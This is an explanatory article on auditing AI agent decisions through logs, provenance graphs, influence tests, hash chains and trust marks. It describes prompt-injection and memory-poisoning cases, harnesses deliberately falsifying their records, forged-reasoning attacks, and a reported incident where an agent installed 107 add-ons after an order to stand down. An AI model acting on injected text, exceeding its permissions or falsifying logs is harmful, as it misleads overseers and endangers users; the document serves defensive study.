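# Checking which inputs shaped an AI agent's decision: logs, influence tests and human review

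## What it means for an input to shape an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. It makes many small choices that nobody specified, such as which supplier to book, which software to install, or how long to keep a customer logged in. A person may later have to answer for one of those choices and will want to know what it was based on. The agent may have read a request from its user, a dozen files, some notes it saved last week, and several web pages that strangers may have written. Only some of that text changed what the agent did.

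Security researchers have studied how information flows through programs since the 1970s, and in 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a common vocabulary for recording where a piece of data came from. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on both and find that agents need more than these provide. The 2013 vocabulary can record that a step used a document, but it has no term for a document being a good reason for a conclusion.

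### The loop, the harness and the context

The model only produces text. Software called the harness assembles what the model reads and carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from a list of items and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, so each prompt normally contains all of the previous one. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text exceeds a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter stand-in.

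The context is all the text the model receives before it makes a given choice. By the middle of a task, the context is long and has many authors. Codex gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight the item should carry. The role is only a rough guide to who wrote the item. Bolin's list of messages with the role "user" includes one in which the harness describes the working directory and another that gathers standing instructions from several places. The user may not have typed either of them during the session.

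*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, traces the weakness to the design of language models. The models process a sequence of word fragments, with no mechanism to mark some as privileged. Developers can add delimiters around outside text, but an attacker can write delimiters too.

### Trusted and untrusted inputs

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) classify a coding agent's inputs as trusted or untrusted according to where each text came from. When a developer starts a session, the trusted inputs are the developer's request, the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer has configured) and the developer's private settings. Text from the code repository or a command's output is untrusted. This includes instruction files that load automatically, because any contributor to the project could have altered them.

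"Untrusted" describes who could have written a text, not whether the text is true. A software package's official manual is untrusted in this sense because neither the agent's user nor its operator wrote it, but it is usually right. Under Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models, Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool while being sceptical of unreliable websites. It should treat any instruction in either as information, not as a command it must obey.

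In a prompt injection, someone puts text into content that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison, who named the problem in 2022, traces it to the trait that makes language models useful, which is that they follow instructions written in ordinary language, whoever wrote them. Bouras and colleagues describe a tampered test file that prints an official-looking notice about a changed signing key, along with a replacement key that the attacker controls. An agent that switches to that key lets the attacker forge logins.

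Public web pages already contain text written to manipulate AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google researchers scanned successive archives of public pages and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

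Developers train models to resist instructions that conflict with those from a higher-priority source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool output last. Training a small model on this ranking raised its score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one test of conflicts between developer and user. But the ranking is for resolving conflicts between instructions, so it is of little help when a web page shapes a decision without containing any instruction.

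### Steering without an instruction

A page that only recommends something can also change an agent's choice. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) had models choose a travel service after reading a page of reviews. The researchers had planted a quarter of the reviews to favour one fictitious provider, and none of these addressed the model or told it to do anything. The models picked that provider for 0.7% of requests when nothing was planted, 60.4% when the planted reviews described a danger at the competitors, and 66.0% when the researchers planted commands.

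A recommendation's influence varies greatly with its content and with the model. Reviews that only praised the provider reached 6.8%, while those that compared it favourably with its rivals on concrete qualities reached 9.3% to 87.9% across six models. Most of those models were small or cheap, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

It is harder to say whether such a review is an attack or an argument. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) separates content that a reader can assess and reject from content that exploits how the reader processes text, but acknowledges that the boundary is not always clean. An honest forum post and a planted one can match word for word, so a human reviewer cannot tell them apart from the text alone. The reviewer also has to find out where the post came from and how it affected the decision.

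### An agent adds login sessions

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to add login sessions to a web service so that visitors stay logged in for a while after entering a password. The request doesn't specify a time limit or a package (ready-made code that others publish for reuse). During the run, the agent reads five things.

| Input | Who could have written it | What it contains |
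|---|---|---|
| User's request | The developer | Add login sessions |
| Project policy | The security lead, who alone may change the file | Sessions may last 24 hours at most |
| Official package documentation | The maintainers of package K | How K works and how to set the session length |
| Public forum post | Anyone | A recommendation of K with 30-day sessions |
| Saved note | The agent, during an earlier run | A summary of the forum post |

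The agent installs package K, sets a limit of 24 hours and writes the code. The tests pass.

A developer who sees a working login page has little reason to look further. But neither the request nor the policy mentions a package, and the documentation mostly explains how to use K once somebody has chosen it. Only the post and the note recommend K, and the note summarizes the post.

The note is the easiest of the five to misjudge because it sits in the agent's own storage, in the agent's own words. A reader could take it for something the team had worked out, but its content comes from a stranger. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an attack, demonstrated by the security firm Forcepoint, that follows the same path. A travel assistant took in hidden text from a web page and stored it in long-term memory as a useful fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended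 the attacker's fake provider.

### Available, read, influential, supporting, authoritative

An input can relate to a decision in five different ways, and a reviewer who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion about package K.

An input was available if the agent could have opened it, and it was read if the harness put its text into the context. Suppose the search that turned up the forum post also returned nine other threads, and the agent opened none of them. All ten were available, but only the forum post was read. Wang and colleagues call this second relation "Use". The harness can log it directly because it supplies the text. But a step can take in ten documents and depend on only one, so logging that the agent read a policy doesn't establish that the agent followed it.

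An input influenced the decision if the decision, or its probability, would have been different without that input. Ordinary logs don't record this, so someone has to establish it, for instance by removing the input and running the step again. Wang and colleagues also separate what made a step happen at all from what shaped its details. The forum post might have led the agent to install a package instead of writing the session code itself, or it might only have led the agent to choose K over another package.

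An input supports a decision if its content is a good reason for that decision. An outsider can judge this by comparing the two, without knowing how the run went. Documentation that describes how K protects sessions against forgery supports choosing K, even if the agent opened the page only after settling on K. Text the agent never read can also count for or against a decision. If one of the nine unopened threads linked to a report of a security hole in K, that report would count against K, but it would not appear in any record of what the agent read.

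An input can also influence a decision without supporting it. Wang and colleagues describe a case where removing a tool's output changes the agent's action, even though the output does not justify the conclusion. A reviewer should then record the influence and leave the support blank. The forum post may be another such case. If its author wrote only that K "works great", the post could have determined the agent's choice despite being a very weak reason for it.

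That leaves authority, which is permission for a source to settle a particular part of a decision. The login decision has two parts, the time limit and the package. The policy settles the time limit, whatever the forum post recommends, but not the package. The request left the agent to choose the package on its merits, and the documentation is evidence about K's merits but doesn't oblige anyone to adopt K. The post and the note have no authority over either part. It was still acceptable to read them, since many human developers find packages through forums and then check them, but someone had to examine any package the post suggested.

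The agent did not follow the post's advice on session length, but it may have followed its advice on the package without checking it. A reviewer who notices only the 24-hour limit could easily conclude that the agent had been properly sceptical of the post.

Authority also depends on who controls the source. The policy can settle the time limit because only the security lead may change the file. If any contributor could edit it, Bouras and colleagues would class it as untrusted text, like the rest of the repository, whatever its title.

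Their own remedy is to set the agent's permissions outside the model's context. Before the agent opens any file, the harness lists the permitted reads, writes and commands, using only the trusted request and the names of the project's files, and stores the list where the model cannot change it. In their tests, an injected action went through in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the alternatives. This is a large improvement, but the scheme does not determine which sources may influence the choice among permitted actions. An agent that may edit the project's list of packages can still add K to it on anybody's recommendation. Wang and colleagues leave open whether to add an explicit "authorised by" relation to their vocabulary.

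K may still be the best package available, and the passing tests are evidence that the code works, but they don't show why the agent chose K. An agent that installs whatever a forum post recommends will get good results as long as the posts are honest. If someone plants a post recommending a hostile package, the tests may still pass and the run may look the same.

### Would the decision have been different?

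Influence is the hardest of the five relations to establish, because it concerns a run that did not take place. Let C be the context at the moment of choice, x one of the inputs in it, and d the decision. Then x influenced d if

P(d | C) ≠ P(d | C without x).

The definition uses probabilities because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same context can lead to K in one run and another package in the next. The difference between the two probabilities gives the size and direction of the influence. An input can also work against the agent's final decision. For example, the forum post, which mentioned 30 days, may well have made the 24-hour limit less likely.

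The definition can miss the influence of two inputs that have the same content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post and a note both recommend K, and the agent chooses K in 90% of runs with all its inputs. It chooses K in 88% of runs without the post, 89% without the note and 20% without either. A reviewer who removes one input at a time will report that neither made much difference, even though removing both lowers the rate by 70 percentage points. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is common in agent runs, where the same claim often appears in a page, in a summary of the page and in a plan based on the summary.

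In the login case, the two inputs are not independent, because the agent's saved note came from the post. "Without the post" can therefore mean two things. Deleting the post only from the present context leaves the note in place, and the post's influence is then 2 points. If nobody had ever written the post, the agent would not have saved the note either, and the influence would be 70 points. A reviewer who wants to know how much a stranger's recommendation counted needs the second figure. To get it, the reviewer must first learn from the record of an earlier run that the note came from the post.

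Outside experiments, there is often only one run to examine. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports an incident at a university lab, where the lead researcher forwarded an agent a social media thread about a developer tool for discussion. Six hours earlier, the agent had recommended installing the same tool, then acknowledged an order to stand down. Within twelve minutes of receiving the thread, it installed 107 add-ons, overwrote a registry and attempted a command with administrator rights. Nobody had planted anything in the thread, and it contained no request for an installation.

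The thread is a plausible cause, since the logs show no comparable incident in about two weeks of operation with the same access. Other factors may also have contributed. The agent had favoured the tool before the thread arrived, its standing instructions told it to be resourceful before asking, and it took the researcher's one-word message "continué", meaning "keep talking", as approval. Cuadros and Maiga accept that a single case cannot show what would have happened with different content. They treat the agent's later explanation as a self-report and do not credit the agent with special access to the cause.

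### What a reviewer needs to find out

The reviewer of the login change starts from much the same position, with one run, a result that looks fine and more than one possible explanation for it. To judge the choice of K, the reviewer needs answers to these questions:

- What text did the agent have in its context when it chose K, and could anyone have altered the record since?
- Which parts of that text could an outsider have written, counting anything the agent had copied or summarised into its own notes?
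- Would the agent have chosen K without the post, without the note, and without either?
- If the agent gives a reason for choosing K, how much is that reason worth as evidence?
- What should appear on the reviewer's screen, so that a forum post doing the work of a policy stands out?
- Who, or what, reads the log when it is too long for a person?
- Which of these records does the law oblige anyone to keep?

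## Recording what the agent read and did

A reviewer who opens the project the next morning finds the new login code, a line that adds package K to the project's list of packages, and perhaps a sentence from the agent describing its change. The reviewer finds no mention of a forum post. Neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects all of a large codebase, so the evidence a reviewer needs exists only if the software around the model records it, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026).

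### What the log has to hold

To reconstruct the choice of K, the reviewer has to recover what the model received at that moment and what the harness did with the reply.

| Record | In the login run | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context sent to the model | The full request to which the model replied with K | What the model had to go on |
| Each tool call, with arguments and result | The search, the page fetches, the install command and its output | How the agent found K, and which version it installed |
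| Source and retrieval time of each input | The post's address and the minute the harness fetched it | Who could have written the text, and which version of it the agent read |
| Reads and writes of saved notes | The earlier run in which the agent wrote the note, and the text it summarised | The link from the note to the post |
| Messages between agents | Anything a helper agent reported back | Where a claim entered the run |
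| Model and configuration versions | Model name, sampling settings, system prompt, tool descriptions | The means to run the step again under the same conditions |
| Human approvals | The person, the time and the exact command | Whether anyone agreed to K in particular |

The recorded context has to be the text of the request sent to the model. The conversation on the developer's screen is a poor substitute, because the harness adds standing instructions, trims long outputs and may drop older material before sending the request.

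Agents often run several tool calls at once. If a harness matches results to calls in the order the results arrive, and the second call finishes first, its result goes to the first call. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, draws on building one harness and testing ten others by hand. Joshi's rule is to give every call an identifier and store exactly one result under it, even if the call failed or never started. The harness should also log any action with outside effects before running it. Otherwise a crash just after the command runs could leave K installed with no record of the command.

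Compliance guidance discussed in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls for much the same fields, including the person who authorised the operation. It also calls for recording each event as it happens, rather than reconstructing it after the work is over.

A log can record an approval without showing what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no grant covering the email. The confirmation shows that something happened in the interface under a person's account, but not that this person approved that recipient and that attachment. In the login run, the developer might have agreed to "install dependencies" without seeing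 the name K, so the log should record the approved command word for word.

### Why the harness should write it

The model could write its own account of the run, which would be much easier for people to read. Developers on a scientific software project tried something similar, linking readable session logs to each development task. Their paper, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), reports that the AI-written summaries shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. It suggests standing instructions for the agent to preserve key decisions. That may help, but the account still comes from the system under review, and text that steers the agent's choices could also steer its summary.

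The harness can copy the context and tool results as they pass, without interpreting them. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, places recorders at the points an agent must pass through to do anything: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes and task handoffs. The recorders are ordinary programs, so they don't follow instructions in the content they record.

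### What standard monitoring tools keep

Many developers already collect monitoring data through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe a run as a series of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. The span for a model call has fields for the provider, the sampling settings, the number of word fragments in the input and output, and the reason the model stopped. Separate fields record the model the harness requested and the model that produced the response, which matters because a general model name can point to different versions over time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's identifier and version.

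Under the conventions, monitoring tools can record the text of instructions, inputs and outputs, but should not do so by default because these are large and often sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. With default settings, the log of the login run would show that the agent called a fetching tool and later a command tool, and that the prompt grew in between, but it would not include the address of the forum post or the command that installed K.

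Even with the optional fields turned on, a log may hold only an identifier and a relevance score for each document found by a search. That is the recommended minimum, and it is of little use once someone has edited the document. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. A team that wants to answer questions about influence should probably do this from the start, since nobody can recover the text afterwards.

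The format is also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

### The run as a graph

Even a complete log only lists events in chronological order. It shows that the agent fetched the post and later installed K, but not whether the two are connected. The survey by Wang and colleagues therefore models a run as a graph, with points for the things in the run and labelled arrows for the relations between them.

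The graph has two kinds of points. An evidence unit is an item whose content someone could compare with other content, such as a request, a web page, a tool's output or a saved note. An execution unit is an event with an actor, a start time and an end time, such as a search or a write to memory. A single line in an ordinary log often combines the two, so turning a log into a graph means separating each call from its output.

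This division comes from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 vocabulary, which distinguishes entities (things), activities (things that happen) and agents (whoever is responsible). The survey takes Use, Generate and Derive from PROV unchanged, gives four other PROV relations a stricter meaning, and adds Support and Contradict.

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step took in an item | Read the harness log |
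| Generate | A step produced an item | Read the harness log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log, if the store keeps versions |
| Derive | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Trace where the content came from |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | Run again without it, unless the harness itself starts the step on an event |
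| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Run again without it, or track the flow of data |
| Support | An item is a good reason for a claim or step | Compare the contents |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Compare the contents |
| Invalidate | Later evidence, at least as authoritative, makes a claim, note or plan unusable | Compare the contents, dates and authority |

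Trigger and Depend-on are both forms of influence. Order in time is deliberately not on the list, so reading the post before installing K is not enough to justify an arrow between the two events.

In words, the graph of the login run looks like this:

- In the earlier run, a fetch generated the text of the forum post. The next step used that text and generated the saved note, which therefore derives from the post.
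- In the present run, the step that chose K used the request, the policy, the documentation, the post and the note. It generated an install command.
- The policy supports the 24-hour limit.
- Whether the choice of K depends on the post, on the note or on either is unknown.

A reviewer can draw every Use and Generate arrow here from a good log. They can add the Derive arrow if they have the earlier run's log, and the Support arrow if they read the policy. They most want the arrow from the choice of K back to the post, but they can't establish it by reading alone.

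For this reason Wang and colleagues label each arrow with its origin. Instrumented arrows come from the software that ran the agent, and inferred ones from a later judgement by a person or a model. Declared arrows, the weakest kind, come from the agent's own statements, such as a citation in its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore advise anyone building an auditable agent that logging each step is detailed enough, and that the remaining resources should go towards the ability to rerun steps and clear rules for the people who judge support. Logging every word fragment would take far more resources and still record no Depend-on or Support arrows.

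The survey began with 15 works and followed citations backwards and forwards until it had 71: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards. It reports three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use of it, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and auditing.
- None of the 25 entries in its catalogue of benchmarks tests the whole chain, from evidence and tools through memory to the final result and its repair.
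- The systems it reviews rarely report any protection of their records against later changes.

The paper's selection and coding were done without an independent second coder, and the paper warns that a work's absence from its tables isn't evidence that the work doesn't exist. The gap in protection has already narrowed a little, at least in theory, because several designs for tamper-evident agent logs appeared between July and September 2026.

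### Where capture breaks

The login run is short. Longer runs lose information in ways that leave the log looking complete.

In a long run, a summary that replaces older text may omit its sources. Suppose the summary of the login run contains the line "K is the usual choice for sessions". The model now works from that sentence, without the author or address of the post it came from. If the harness overwrites the old conversation, the post's text can't be recovered. Jarmak recommends keeping an untouched source record and treating anything distilled from it as a separate item that points back to the original. A developer can then redo a bad summary from the source record.

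Saved notes cause the same problem across runs. Wang and colleagues want each note to carry its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it and the kind of transformation used. The memory systems they reviewed were built mainly for recall and personalization. All of them could write and retrieve notes, but none fully handled conflicts between notes or checked a note against its evidence. Security tools outside the memory system did better, but they kept their findings only for the current session. With just a run number and an address, the reviewer could have traced the login note back to the post.

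An agent may also hand research to a helper agent. If the helper reads ten threads and returns "use K", the main agent's log records that message but not the threads. To trace the claim to its sources, the reviewer needs the helper's own log and an identifier that links it to the message. Wang and colleagues found far fewer works on this problem than on tools or memory.

Web pages can change after the agent has read them. If the forum post's author edits it between the two runs, the note summarises a version that the agent did not see in the present run. A reviewer who opens the address next week may find a third version or a deleted page. The harness therefore has to save the text it received and the time it received it, because the address alone may no longer lead to that text.

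Finally, the log may lack the model's reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it, or a sealed block that the harness can store but not read. Wang and colleagues point out that visible reasoning is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the choice, so its absence matters less to the reviewer than one might expect. Rerunning a step raises a more practical difficulty. Joshi notes that some models need their signed reasoning back with the next request, and that a provider may reject it after a switch of model. The harness then has to strip the reasoning out, and unless it logs the removal, the reviewer will be testing a different context from the one that produced K.

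### From a line of code back to the session

Software reviewers usually start from the code. They see the line that adds K and want to find the agent session that produced it. Several tools store this link in Git, the system most developers use to track changes to a project's files.

*Tracybot* (2026) lets a developer click on a highlighted line to see the task that produced it. The tool attaches short notes to each commit (a saved set of changes), keeps snapshots of the files, and follows each line through the history. It still attributes code to the agent after small human edits, such as renaming, as long as the old and new versions of the changed block score above 0.75 on a measure of textual similarity. This rule is sensible for formatting changes. But if a developer changed the session limit from 24 hours to 720 within a longer block, the similarity could easily stay above the threshold,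 and the tool would attribute the developer's policy breach to the agent.

A task also doesn't fully explain the code written for it. The line that installs K was written for the task "add login sessions", which explains why there is session code but not why the agent chose K. The git-ai project, which *Lore* (2026) describes, links each AI-written line to the agent, the model and the transcript. A reviewer could find the forum post in the transcript if it includes what the tools returned. *TraceCoder* (2026) links each change in a snippet of code to the test failure that prompted it, which is closer to a cause, but there is no such link for a choice that passes its tests the first time.

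*Lore* puts the context of a decision into the commit message, where later agents and developers will see it. It is the only one of these formats aimed specifically at design choices. When the agent writes the message, however, it gives only the agent's declared reason. The agent could write "chose K for its security record" after a run in which it never looked at that record.

Links between session transcripts and commits are still rare in public code. According to *Between the Commits* (2026), the AIDev data set covers 932,791 code contributions by agents but contains no session transcripts. SWE-chat does link transcripts to commits in 205 projects, with a median of eight sessions per project.

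### A hash chain with three records

So far the reviewer has trusted that the log is the one the harness wrote. A tamper-evident log reduces the need for that trust by using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of content. The same content always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one.

In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the record before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, computes it from three things: the previous hash, the record's sequence number and its content. With H for the hash function, r₁ to r₃ for the contents and h₀ for a fixed starting value:

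h₁ = H(h₀, 1, r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, 2, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, 3, r₃)

For the login run, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters, the log might read:

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched the forum post | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Read the project policy | 7a1c | e05b |
| 3 | Installed package K | e05b | 41d9 |

Suppose someone wants to hide the forum post and changes record 1 to "Fetched the official documentation". Anyone who recomputes the record's hash will now get, say, 93fe, while the log has 7a1c. If the editor replaces 7a1c with 93fe, record 2 no longer matches, because it still gives 7a1c as the previous hash. Correcting that changes record 2's hash, which breaks record 3, and so on, so the editor has to redo every record after the one they changed.

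An editor who controls the whole file can recompute the three hashes almost instantly, and the new chain, which now ends in c872, passes every internal check. Deleting record 3 is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

Both tricks fail if someone else has recorded the chain's earlier state. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes each of an agent's actions as one line in such a chain. An outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. In this example, the witness would hold "3, 41d9". A rewritten log ending in c872 wouldn't match the stored hash, and a shortened log would have fewer than three records.

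The witness has to be someone the operator cannot pressure. A log kept within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that this still requires trusting the operator. An operator could also show one log to the auditor and another to the customer. *NovaFabric* (2026) counters this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it. The interval between checks also matters, because a daily check gives the operator up to a day to rewrite the newest records.

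An intact chain may also lack the content the agent read. Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary instead of raw values, and *aiAuthZ* can erase old content while the chain still verifies. This helps privacy, but a reviewer may have firm proof that the agent fetched something and no way to read it.

### Events that never reached the log

A chain protects only the records in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, lists completeness as a non-goal. It guarantees the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it.

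In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were written and had not been changed afterwards.

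Gaps like these also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records from one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and the records showed no sign of the gap. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from several harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

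The outside witness, which Help Net Security presents as the way to close this gap, works for records that somebody deletes after a checkpoint but not for events that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this with two possible histories in which the agent's log lists the same two approved emails. In one, the agent sent only those emails. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The logs, hashes, signatures and witnessed checkpoints are identical, so any check based only on them must give the same result for both histories. If that result is "a person approved every email", it is false for the second history.

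*HANSARD* numbers each channel's entries in a separate sequence, so a missing entry shows up as a gap. This helps a little, but only for channels that have a recorder.

The better remedy is a second record from a separate source. In another of Zhao's invented cases, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails, but the mail server, which another team runs, shows four. The auditor now knows that something is missing, but still can't say that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account.

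Dai and colleagues built such a second record, a ledger, for coding agents. A separate program between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and another component logged the processes that ran and the files that changed. The harness could not write to the ledger, and on the main test runs it could reach the model only through the copying program. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Entries found only in the ledger were ones the harness had omitted, and entries found only in the harness's record were ones it had invented or altered.

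The comparison rules were set in advance and then tested on runs with a model from another vendor. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less accurate in an earlier set of runs, where at least two of three human readers flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

A copy of the model's traffic can also miss changes made before the data reaches the model. When the researchers made a harness change a failing test into a passing one before the model saw it, the false result entered both records. Comparing them with the log of processes caught all 11 such cases, because the log showed that the test program had ended with an error code. The evidence covers five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the method would work over a run of several days. The ledger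 needed to be only slightly larger than the records it checked, although the researchers' own way of storing it took nearly three times as much space as those records.

For the login run, a ledger of this kind would contain every request to the model in full, including the forum post, regardless of what the harness saved. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps one. Thirteen have no record that an outsider could check, and the other three have just an append-only log that the framework keeps of its own activity.

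## Marking untrusted inputs and following them through the run

A complete log of the login run contains the forum post word for word, but it lists the post alongside the request and the policy and doesn't show that a stranger could have written it. A trust mark is a label, stored next to a piece of text, that adds this information by recording how much the agent's operator trusts the text's source. Taint tracking carries the marks forward as the agent turns its inputs into notes, plans and commands.

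Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes three steps: label all the data an agent takes in, pass the labels on to everything the agent derives from it, and check them before the agent acts. Security engineers mostly want the check because it can block a harmful action, but the labels are more useful to a reviewer because they show which parts of the run untrusted text could have influenced.

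### Who assigns a mark, and on what basis

During a run, the harness marks inputs using rules that a person wrote in advance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compare eight academic designs in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and find that a developer or administrator most often sets these rules at deployment. Other designs rely on security specialists or ask end users which tools they trust. Asking users assumes that they know where each tool gets its text.

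The simplest rules label an input by the channel it came through. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which results from a company database count as trusted and results from a public web search count as untrusted. The harness can apply such a rule without examining the content, because it makes the tool calls itself. A rule based on who wrote the input needs some proof of authorship, such as a mail server's check on the sender's address.

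The most precise rules mark content by who can edit it. In one version of Costa and colleagues' scheme, a text's mark is the set of people who could have written it. In the login run, the request would be marked {developer}, the policy {security lead}, the documentation {maintainers of K} and the forum post {anyone}.

Some tools come with no rule for marking their output. If the harness treats that output as untrusted by default, it may block harmless work without anyone noticing. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) marks it "unknown" instead. The harness lets the output move through the run until a sensitive action depends on it, then either runs an approved program to replace "unknown" with a definite mark or refuses the action. Marking the output "unknown" also gives reviewers a more accurate record than marking it "untrusted" by default.

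A wrong mark at the start misleads everyone who relies on it later. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The amounts and dates of bank transactions therefore counted as trusted, even though an outsider who sends a payment chooses its amount. In one task, the agent changed a user's password because a transaction looked suspiciously large. The tracking did not flag the change, because the agent had read only fields marked as trusted.

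Until recently, trust labels existed mostly in papers. Wang, Li and Tian found that none of 21 production agent systems offered them to users as of April 2026. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced them for its Agent Framework, where every piece of content is labeled trusted or untrusted and the labels spread automatically through tool calls.

### Repositories, comment sections and saved notes

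Bouras and colleagues treat all text in a code repository as untrusted, whether it comes from a long-time maintainer or a new user. This is safe, but it gives the project policy the same mark as a stranger's test file.

GitHub grades the text instead. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists five levels, based on the author and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the content:

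| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the project has blocked |

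A project sets a minimum level, and a gateway outside the model removes anything below it before the model receives the results. GitHub also logs each removal, so a reviewer can see what the gateway withheld from the agent.

The levels are still coarse. "Merged" means a maintainer accepted a change, perhaps without reading every line, and a private repository can contain contractors' work that nobody has checked. For the login policy, {security lead} is a better mark than "merged" because it names the one person who could have changed the session limit.

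Suppose package K's documentation is on a reputable website, where the maintainers write the page but anyone can add comments below it. Costa and colleagues allow a separate mark for each field of a tool's result, so the page and the comments can be marked differently if the fetching tool returns them as separate fields. If it returns one block of text, the whole block must be marked untrusted, including the maintainers' text. If a developer instead trusts everything from the site's address, a stranger's comment enters the run as trusted as the official documentation.

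The saved note is harder still to mark correctly, because a rule based on channel would mark anything from the agent's own storage as trusted. The harness has to give the note the forum post's mark when the agent writes it and keep that mark until a later run opens the note. Some designs erase all marks at the end of a run, so the note would lose its mark. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory system that stores the mark inside the saved entry and digitally signs both. If someone later changes a note's mark from untrusted to trusted, the signature no longer matches.

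### Why the model can't keep the marks itself

The model can't be relied on to keep track of sources on its own, even when the harness tags each text with its role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) show in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text is written, and that style can outweigh the tags.

Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to each word fragment. They used ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the tags of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool output. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only how tags affect the model's activity.

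The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the tags attributed everything to the user. In a larger test on four models, the researchers tagged users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probes still scored the messages as 76–88% "user" and never as more than 20% "tool".

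This confusion correlates with whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Writing "the following text is from the user" on a web page could make the command register more strongly as user text.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that style is a cause. The researchers added forged reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own, to harmful requests, and 61% of the attacks succeeded. When they reworded the forgeries to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

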